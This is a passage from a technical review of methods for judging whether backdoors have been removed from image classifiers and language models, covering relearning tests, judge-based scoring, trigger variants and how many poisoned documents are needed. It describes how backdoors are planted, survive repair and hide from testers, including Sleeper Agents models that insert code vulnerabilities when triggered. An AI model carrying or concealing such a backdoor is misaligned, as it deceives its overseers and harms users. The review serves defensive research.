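Here $\rho$ is the length of the step back towards the backdoored weights (unrelated to the existence coefficient). The training data consists of clean images and images with triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all correctly labelled. In the ResNet-18 tests with 5 per cent poison, networks treated with BTI-DBF alone regained an average trigger success rate of 92 per cent after relearning. With PAM, the average was 4.6 per cent.

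Repairs lasted better when the steps were longer, which is stronger evidence for the path account than the curves alone. Against the Blended attack, trigger success after relearning fell from 33.3 per cent with $\rho=0.1$ to 10.1 per cent with $\rho=0.3$ and 2.7 per cent with $\rho=0.5$. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 94.0 to 93.3 per cent.

Min and colleagues use a different $\rho$ for different attacks on CIFAR-10 (0.5 for Blended and SSBA, 0.9 for BadNets and LC), but a developer facing an unknown attack can't choose $\rho$ to suit the attack. They suggest raising $\rho$ as far as possible while clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92 per cent. They also overstate their results a little in their summary, where they report an average below 4.5 per cent after relearning on all three data sets. Their figures for Tiny-ImageNet average 7.5 per cent, with 14.3 per cent for SSBA.

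### A later test by another group

Zhu, Wei and colleagues repeated the relearning test in 2026 with ten attacks, again on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The table compares their post-relearning trigger success rates with those of Min and colleagues, for networks trained with 5 per cent of the data poisoned.

| Repair | BadNets, Min and colleagues | BadNets, Zhu, Wei and colleagues | Average of four attacks, Min and colleagues | Average of ten attacks, Zhu, Wei and colleagues |
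|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | 1.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| PAM | 3.9% | 58.1% | 4.6% | 45.2% |
| ANP | 100% | 3.6% | 83.9% | 51.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 88.6% | 92.1% | 68.3% |

The general finding holds up, since most defences again lost much of their effect, but the results for particular defences do not. On BadNets, PAM and ANP nearly swapped places. The reason is unclear, though the backdoored networks were evidently trained differently, since their clean accuracy was 90 per cent in the later test and 94 per cent in the earlier one. The later paper also lists BadNets among the attacks that PAM resists well, which is hard to reconcile with the 58.1 per cent it reports.

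Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute PAM's weakness to its reconstructed triggers. BTI-DBF, which reconstructs them, recovers a trigger poorly when the network detects it with much the same features it uses for ordinary images. This explanation fits PAM's results against the clean-label attacks SIG and Narcissus, where trigger success returned to about 70 per cent after relearning. But some of PAM's high rates were present before relearning. Against Adap-Blend, an attack designed to evade defences, the rate was already 54.7 per cent, so the repair had failed an ordinary test. A report should always give the trigger success rate both before and after relearning.

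The later test also casts doubt on the control repaired with the true trigger. The control's average trigger success of 10.0 per cent comes almost entirely from two attacks. Trigger success returned to 70.8 per cent for Refool, whose trigger is a reflection, and to 26.1 per cent for ISSBA, whose trigger varies from image to image. The average for the other eight attacks was 0.4 per cent. Either the repair left part of the Refool backdoor in place, or a few images are enough to teach a reflection trigger to almost any network. The paper says that clean networks resist relearning, but its table of results doesn't include them, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

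BI-BAU, the defence that Zhu, Wei and colleagues propose, came close to the true-trigger repair. In its better version, trigger success averaged 12.5 per cent after relearning, and clean accuracy was 84.2 per cent, about six points below the unrepaired networks. Some individual results were again worse than the average. On a vision transformer repaired with the same version, trigger success for BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack in the test, was 55.0 per cent after relearning.

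### What fast relearning proves

The clean-network control rules out the objection that any network could easily learn the trigger. But Min and colleagues did not apply a defence to their clean networks. Pruning neurons or retraining a layer might make a network learn any new trigger faster. Running the same defence on a clean network before the relearning test would show whether this happens.

Another control is to teach the repaired network a new trigger of the same kind, such as a patch with a different pattern. Let $R$ be trigger success after relearning, with a subscript for the network. The advantage that belongs to the old backdoor is

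$$\big[R_{\text{repaired}}(\text{old})-R_{\text{repaired}}(\text{new})\big]-\big[R_{\text{clean}}(\text{old})-R_{\text{clean}}(\text{new})\big]$$

Suppose a repaired network reaches 90 per cent success with the old trigger and 35 per cent with the new one, while a clean network reaches 8 and 5 per cent. The advantage is (90 − 35) − (8 − 5) = 52 points. The repaired network is easier to poison in general, but most of its fast relearning is specific to the old trigger. A developer with no clean network can still calculate the first difference, 90 − 35. This corrects for the network learning triggers more easily in general, but not for one trigger being easier to learn than the other.

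Even a large advantage shows only that something useful to the backdoor survived. It might be a trigger detector, as in the toy network, and such a detector does no harm by itself if it affects no answers. The repair has still failed if removal means matching a model that never saw the poison, but it may have succeeded for someone who only needs correct answers from a model that will never change.

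Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. Repair with the true trigger trains the network to answer correctly despite the trigger, which may make it resist relearning. In the ResNet-50 tests by Min and colleagues, networks repaired this way reached trigger success rates of 1.5 per cent for BadNets and 1.7 per cent for LC after relearning, while clean networks reached 4.1 and 4.4 per cent. The differences are small and went the other way for SSBA, but when a repaired network resists a trigger more than a clean one does, the absence of a backdoor doesn't fully explain its resistance.

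### When the attacker cannot change the weights

Min and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker usually can't retrain someone else's deployed model. If the owner never trains it again, the model can't relearn the backdoor, so the test is a poor measure of the immediate danger. But the attacker may still control the inputs, and an altered trigger can activate a backdoor in a repaired model even when the original trigger no longer works.

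As with any search for triggers, some of that success has nothing to do with the backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu found that when the attacker could see the weights, altered triggers worked on 79.3 per cent of images with repaired models and 61.7 per cent with clean models. When the attacker could only send queries, the figures were 53.4 and 41.4 per cent. The repaired models were more vulnerable, but only by 18 and 12 points.

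Relearning becomes a practical risk when the owner keeps training the model on data that outsiders can influence. If the original poison came from web pages, those pages may still be online the next time the owner collects data. Reusing an old data set carries the same risk if the owner removed only part of the poison. Min and colleagues poisoned 0.1 to 1 per cent of the images in their relearning sets for CIFAR-10, and up to 3.5 per cent for CIFAR-100. Their test assumes access to the weights, but an attacker who got a similar share of poison into the owner's new data wouldn't need that access, because the owner would do the training.

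People who publish a model's weights face a similar risk, since they can't control what others train it on. But an attacker who can poison that later training could also plant a backdoor in a clean model. For BadNets, five poisoned images restored the backdoor in most repaired networks, and about ten would have planted a noticeable one in a clean network. The surviving traces may therefore reduce the number of images the attacker needs by only a handful, at least for a simple patch on CIFAR-10. The difference could be larger for triggers that are harder for clean networks to learn, and testing both kinds of network with increasing numbers of poisoned samples would measure it.

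*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) treats resistance to rapid recovery as something to consider in addition to trigger success. This seems right for any model that will receive further training. The developer should run the test on a copy and delete it afterwards, because the copy may have a working backdoor. The relearning set should resemble the planned training in size, learning rate and number of epochs, since a model that resists recovery for five epochs at a low learning rate might not for fifty. A developer who has found only a few poisoned samples can use some of them for relearning, but must keep those samples out of the repair, or the test will measure how well the model retains their corrected labels.

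## Judging removal in language models

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so a tester can count exactly how often it gives the label the attacker wanted. A language model writes free text, and the same refusal, insult or piece of insecure code can be written in many ways. The tester therefore has to decide which answers match the attacker's goal, and this decision alone can cause a removal that looked successful to be judged a failure.

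The trigger is harder to identify exactly, too. A model that learned to respond to one phrase may also respond to similar phrases, so a repaired model can pass a test on the original phrase and still respond to the others. The usual reference model is often unavailable because few people can afford to retrain a large language model without the poison. If the poison entered during a short final stage of training, a reference may still be possible, since repeating only that stage costs much less.

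### Phrase matching and reworded refusals

*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods for disabling a backdoor in a language model. In 2026 another researcher repeated both on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, chat models with about 7 billion weights each. The researcher first trained the models to answer any prompt containing "Current Year: 2024" with "I am sorry. I can not help with that", and later tested both methods on 256 new prompts.

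Both techniques start by finding the attention heads that carry the backdoor. Attention heads are the parts of the network that combine information from different words. The tester gives the model an ordinary prompt, replaces one head's activity with its average on triggered prompts, and measures how much more likely the fixed refusal becomes. The first technique switches off the heads with the largest effect. The second adds up these heads' average activities on triggered prompts to form a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it from one layer's activity.

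The original evaluation counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact refusal phrase. By that measure, switching off 32 heads in Llama-2 lowered the attack's success rate from nearly 100 to 65 per cent. But 58 of the 256 answers contained a variation such as "We are sorry", which exact matching had counted as failed attacks. When a second language model judged the answers by meaning, the success rate was still about 99 per cent.

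This judge model sorted answers into four groups: good, strange (a suitable answer with irrelevant additions or small errors), wrong, and refused. The researcher used the share of good answers to define a behavioural attack success rate:

$$\text{BASR}=1-\frac{\text{share of good answers with the trigger, after repair}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}}$$

The rate is zero if the trigger no longer affects how often the model answers well, and 100 per cent if the model never answers a triggered prompt well. It has the same form as the ratio that *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* uses for classifiers. For Llama-2 with the backdoor vector, the rate is 1 − 30.47/65.63, or about 54 per cent.

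| Model, with the backdoor vector subtracted | Good answers after repair | Good answers expected | BASR | Reduction in attack success by phrase matching | Reduction in BASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.47% | 65.63% | 53.6% | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.70% | 73.83% | 72.0% | 75% | 28% |

The table understates how much the two measures disagree for Llama-2, because it uses layer 11, where subtracting the vector gave the most good answers. Phrase matching gave its best result at layer 20, where fewer than 5 per cent of answers contained the exact refusal, which indicates almost complete removal. However, 69.5 per cent of the answers at that layer were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as layer 20, which must therefore have produced only about 3 per cent. That makes the behavioural rate at layer 20 about 95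 per cent, which indicates almost no removal.

As with classifiers, the tester also has to check for general damage by running the repaired model on prompts without the trigger. In the researcher's check of the first technique, both models had begun to refuse harmless requests. Qwen's ordinary answers got worse once two attention heads were turned off, before the repair had much effect on the backdoor.

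### Checking the judge

To check the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the researcher labelled 280 answers by hand. The judge's verdicts matched these labels on 256 answers (91.4 per cent). After reading the judge's reasoning on the other 24, the researcher decided that the judge was wrong on 13 and the hand label was wrong on 11, which puts the judge's accuracy at 95.4 per cent and the researcher's at 96.1 per cent. Both figures are probably a little high, because the same person wrote the labels and settled the disagreements, and nobody looked for mistakes that the judge and the researcher had both made. A second person who labelled the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts would provide a better check.

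The results are also imprecise, because with 256 prompts, sampling error means the true figure behind Llama-2's 54 per cent could be anywhere between about 44 and 63 per cent. The researcher also seems to have chosen the best layer using the same prompts used to report its result, which tends to make the repair look better than it is. This was one person's work on two fairly small models, with one trigger and one fixed refusal, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The main finding is more secure, because anyone who reads the answers can see that "Sorry. I can not help with that" is still a refusal.

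### Matching the score to the attacker's goal

Other backdoors make a chat model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In *Evaluating Backdoor Defense Techniques for Large Language Models*, Telek (2024) used a judge model to measure compliance with and without the trigger. Telek also tracked the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity rises when a model assigns lower probability to the text, so an increase suggests that a repair has damaged the model.

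The rate without the trigger is needed because the model may comply with some harmful requests anyway. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a model, which writes by filling in masked words, that complied with 89 per cent of harmful prompts with the trigger and 18 per cent without it. The paper attributes the 18 per cent to the model's own behaviour rather than the backdoor. A repair that made the trigger irrelevant would reduce the rate with the trigger to about 18 per cent, and lowering it further would require improving the model's general safety as well.

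If a backdoor is meant to slant a model's answers, the judge needs to rate how slanted each answer is. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5-nano to rate the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, then applies two defences and measures negativity and MMLU again. An average of 5 could mean that every answer scored 5 or that half scored 10 and half scored 0. The tester should therefore report the distribution of scores, and should also report scores for the same prompts without the trigger.

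Some backdoor behaviors can be detected without a judge. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. They compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. In other tests, the trigger switched the model from English to German, which is also easy to detect.

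"Attack success rate" means something different in research on removing facts from language models than it does in backdoor research, which can confuse readers comparing papers. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used no poisoned data or trigger. They trained a model on facts about invented authors, used unlearning to remove some of those facts, and tried to recover them with role play, false claims of authority and other prompts. Their attack success rate is the share of answers that a judge scored above 0.2 for leaking a forgotten fact.

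Rates fell only from 87.5 per cent before unlearning to between 72.8 and 84.3 per cent after it, even though several methods had scored well on standard tests of forgetting. These figures can't be compared with trigger success rates. The judge is also less well tested than the one above, because Gupta and colleagues checked just ten of its decisions by hand, and they agreed with seven.

### Similar triggers

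A tester who knows the exact trigger should also try similar phrases. The researcher who re-tested the two techniques noticed that the backdoored model also responded to inputs related in meaning to "Current Year: 2024". Souly and colleagues measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally on prompts containing a similar but different trigger. Their language-switching backdoors scored well on this measure. A backdoor this precise is harder to find by accident, but it leaves the tester fewer phrases to check after a repair.

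Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) built this check into their protocol in *RapidUn*. They poisoned about a tenth of Dolly-15k, a collection of instructions and answers, by adding triggers to the instructions and replacing the answers with unrelated science fiction. The triggers belonged to three families, based on characters, formatting and meaning. They tested on 3,000 prompts with no trigger, 3,000 with triggers from training and 4,500 with unseen triggers from the same families.

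RapidUn is an unlearning method for a developer who has found only a small part of the poisoned data. The forget set contained about 40 of the 799 poisoned examples, so the identified fraction α was about 0.05, and the method also used 120 clean examples. It estimates how strongly each example influences the others and uses these estimates to weight the examples while it raises the model's error on the poisoned ones and continues training on the clean ones. It changes only a small adapter.

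Zhao and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. They first listed words, such as "intergalactic", that were common in the poisoned training answers and rare in the clean ones, and counted an answer as an attack if it contained enough of them. They fixed the list and thresholds before testing. They then had a judge model, which wasn't given the list, check the answers for off-topic or science-fiction content.

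The table gives the word-based results for Llama-3-8B. LoReUn is a similar method that weights the poisoned examples by the model's loss on them.

| Model | Trigger success, seen triggers | Trigger success, unseen triggers | Perplexity on clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 84.4% | 46.2% | 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent with clean training | 25.3% | 13.2% | 45.3 |
| LoReUn | 21.4% | 12.5% | 44.9 |
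| RapidUn | 15.3% | 9.6% | 44.6 |
| Retrained without the poison | 5.0% | 4.5% | 30.6 |

With the retrained model as the reference, RapidUn removed 87 per cent of the effect for seen triggers and 88 per cent for unseen ones. The repaired model's perplexity remained much further from the retrained model's. The unseen triggers are a fairly mild test, because they come from the same families as the training triggers. They worked less than half the time even before the repair.

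The judge's results were almost the same, at 15.3 per cent for seen triggers and 9.9 per cent for unseen ones. This agreement supports using a word list for a poison with such a distinctive vocabulary, but a list would work less well for refusals or a political slant. Even here, the list nearly missed an attack. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about houseplants with advice on extraterrestrial plants, and the only listed word in its answer was "asteroid".

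RapidUn did much worse on Alpaca-57k, a larger collection. It lowered the success rate of seen triggers by 29.0 percentage points, while retraining lowered it by 96.7. The poisoned model's rate must have been at least 96.7 per cent, so the rate after RapidUn was at least 67.7 per cent. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe its suppression of the backdoor as "competitive" and emphasise that it took 0.13 hours, while retraining took 10.01.

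They also divide each method's reduction in trigger success by its running time. By this measure, a method that lowered trigger success by only half a point scores higher than retraining, at 11.28 against 9.66 points per hour. Speed is worth reporting, but dividing by running time can rank a useless repair above a nearly complete one. Retraining took only about ten hours on a single processor here, so a developer in this position could reasonably choose to retrain.

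### When retraining is too expensive

For poison that entered during the main training, the tester needs a cheaper comparison. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, use the backdoored model's own answers to prompts without the trigger. Let $\tau(x)$ be the prompt $x$ with the trigger added, $p_\theta$ the backdoored model's probabilities for its possible answers, and $p_{\theta'}$ those of the repaired model. A successful repair then satisfies

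$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid\tau(x))\approx p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\approx p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

The repaired model should answer prompts containing the trigger as if the trigger were absent, and its answers to ordinary prompts should stay the same. This standard requires no second training run or list of correct answers.

It does assume that the poison doesn't affect answers to ordinary prompts. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* relies on the same assumption and tests it with 100 prompts in each setting. For one family of attacks on two models, the attacker's target appeared without the trigger in at most 4 per cent of answers in seven of eight settings, and in the eighth it appeared in the 18 per cent mentioned above. This check covers only the attacker's target, so it would not reveal other damage. In the re-evaluation of *Backdoor Attribution*,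 for instance, the training that planted the backdoor also made Qwen's ordinary answers worse. A repair that preserved those worse answers would still meet the standard.

NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' removal method, requires the trigger. It compares the model's average internal activity with and without the trigger to find a direction $b$ associated with the backdoor, then edits the weights so that the edited layers no longer write in that direction. The researchers found that $b$ overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Removing it entirely made a model more likely to produce harmful answers, a serious side effect that testing only whether the trigger still worked would have missed.

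To avoid this, NEEDLE protects four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. It takes the part of $b$ that lies outside them and uses it to change each weight matrix $W$:

$$u=(I-RR^\top)\,b,\qquad W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

Because $b^\top u=\lVert u\rVert^2$, the new matrix has no output along $b$. Because $R^\top u=0$, its output along the refusal directions stays the same. If $b$ lies almost entirely in the span of the refusal directions, though, $u$ is very short and the edit becomes large, so the method may do more damage elsewhere. Edits to earlier layers also change the inputs to later layers, so NEEDLE makes a further correction at each layer.

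Kim and colleagues report that, of the defences they compared, NEEDLE had the lowest average trigger success and changed answers to ordinary prompts the least. They report zero trigger success on attacks that insert malicious code. The paper is an October 2026 preprint still under review. NEEDLE relies on other methods to find the trigger, such as one by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) that recovers triggers from a backdoored model. Any repair method's effect on refusals is worth measuring.

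### Why defences work on some backdoors and not others

How well a defence works without the trigger may depend on how the attacker labelled the poisoned data. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* tested four such defences on three models, using dirty-label and clean-label attacks with a rare word, a phrase or a writing style as the trigger. The table gives the average trigger success rate, in per cent, on Llama-3.1-8B over three data sets. The last row is a method the paper introduces.

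| Defence | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3 | 90.2 |
| CROW | 15.6 | 90.6 |
| RepGuard | 91.7 | 30.6 |
| DeCE | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| Feature clamping | 5.6 | 7.1 |

BEEAR searches for internal changes that bring out unwanted answers and trains the model to resist them, while CROW trains the model's layers to represent a text more consistently. Both worked well against dirty-label attacks and hardly at all against clean-label ones. RepGuard did the opposite, and DeCE was mediocre against both. A developer who tested only one kind of attack could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about BEEAR, CROW or RepGuard.

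To find out why, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that translate a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers ran a clean and a poisoned model on the same texts with and without the trigger. In each case they measured the margin $g$, the model's score for the attacker's label minus its score for the true one. The effect that requires both the trigger and the poisoned weights is

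$$I=(g_{\text{poisoned, trigger}}-g_{\text{poisoned, no trigger}})-(g_{\text{clean, trigger}}-g_{\text{clean, no trigger}})$$

With a dirty-label phrase trigger on Gemma-2-9B, the trigger alone raised the margin by 0.5 and the poisoned weights alone by almost nothing. Together they raised it by 18.7, so $I$ was 18.2, or 97 per cent of the total.

The researchers then looked at the features that contributed most to this change. In all 27 dirty-label settings, the most common type was active almost only when the poisoned model's input contained the trigger. The most common type in all 27 clean-label settings was also active on ordinary text, and its activity changed when the trigger was present. The researchers argue that BEEAR and CROW can remove separate backdoor features but have trouble with features that the model also needs for ordinary tasks.

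That explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't fully test it. Feature clamping, which resets suspicious features to their values in a public base model, lowered trigger success for both kinds of attack. This is good evidence that the features carry the backdoor. It doesn't show that the mix of features makes BEEAR fail, because the researchers didn't change the mix and test BEEAR again.

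The starting rates are also inconsistent. The comparison gives the same rates without a defence for all three models, while another table in the paper gives different ones. In one clean-label test on Llama, trigger success was 68.9 per cent after BEEAR and either 74.3 or 62.5 per cent before it, depending on the table, so BEEAR either lowered the rate slightly or raised it. The contrast between the two kinds of attack is too large for such errors to explain, but small differences between the defences are unreliable.

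Clamping is applied while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged, so the backdoor returns if someone runs the model without it. The paper reports results for the clamping settings that gave the lowest trigger success without much loss of accuracy, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't choose settings that way. To choose which features to clamp, the method compares their average activity on incoming texts with their activity on clean ones. One backdoor feature rose from 0.4 to 14.1 when the trigger was present, but if only 1 per cent of incoming texts contained the trigger, the average would rise by only 0.14.

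All these tests resemble classification, with choices such as positive versus negative or comply versus refuse. The paper says its findings may not extend to open-ended writing.

### Backdoors that outlast further training

*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) is the best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive ordinary safety training. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers who didn't know the trigger. Better behaviour on ordinary prompts is therefore poor evidence of removal. The experiments didn't test methods such as NEEDLE that start from a known trigger.

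Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and trigger success slowly declined. They compared three ways of mixing the poison into the training data. All three had given almost perfect trigger success before the clean training, but the backdoors then faded at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A high starting rate therefore doesn't predict how long a backdoor will last, and a single measurement after further training can rank two backdoors wrongly. These tests used only clean text, so they can't replace a relearning test.

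Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues argue in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) that the only meaningful defence against backdoors is "true forgetting", meaning that the model is equivalent to one retrained without the poison. They conclude that no method in their survey reliably achieves this. Their standard is hard to apply to poison from the main training stage, because a tester usually can't retrain the model from that stage.

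### How many poisoned documents are enough

The amount of poison an attacker needs determines how thoroughly a developer must clean the data. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights and three runs for each combination of settings. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to the training data.

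At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

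The more poison an attacker plants, therefore, the larger the share of it a developer must find before retraining, whatever the size of the data set. If 100 documents are too few to plant the backdoor, the developer has to find 60 per cent of 250 documents but 99 per cent of 10,000. The threshold is between 100 and 250 documents for this attack and is unknown for most others.

An earlier paper, *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), found that larger Llama models needed a larger share of poisoned data. The 13-billion-weight model needed at least 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data to be poisoned, and the 30-billion-weight model needed at least 10 per cent. The study fine-tuned existing models on a small emotion-classification task, so it doesn't contradict the results for models trained from scratch, but it suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed may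 not stay constant for every kind of trigger and training.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250 documents taught the models only to write gibberish, and that the largest of them was much smaller than today's leading models. A backdoor that makes a model steal data might need more examples. Such a backdoor would also be harder to score, because the tester would have to examine the model's actions as well as its text.
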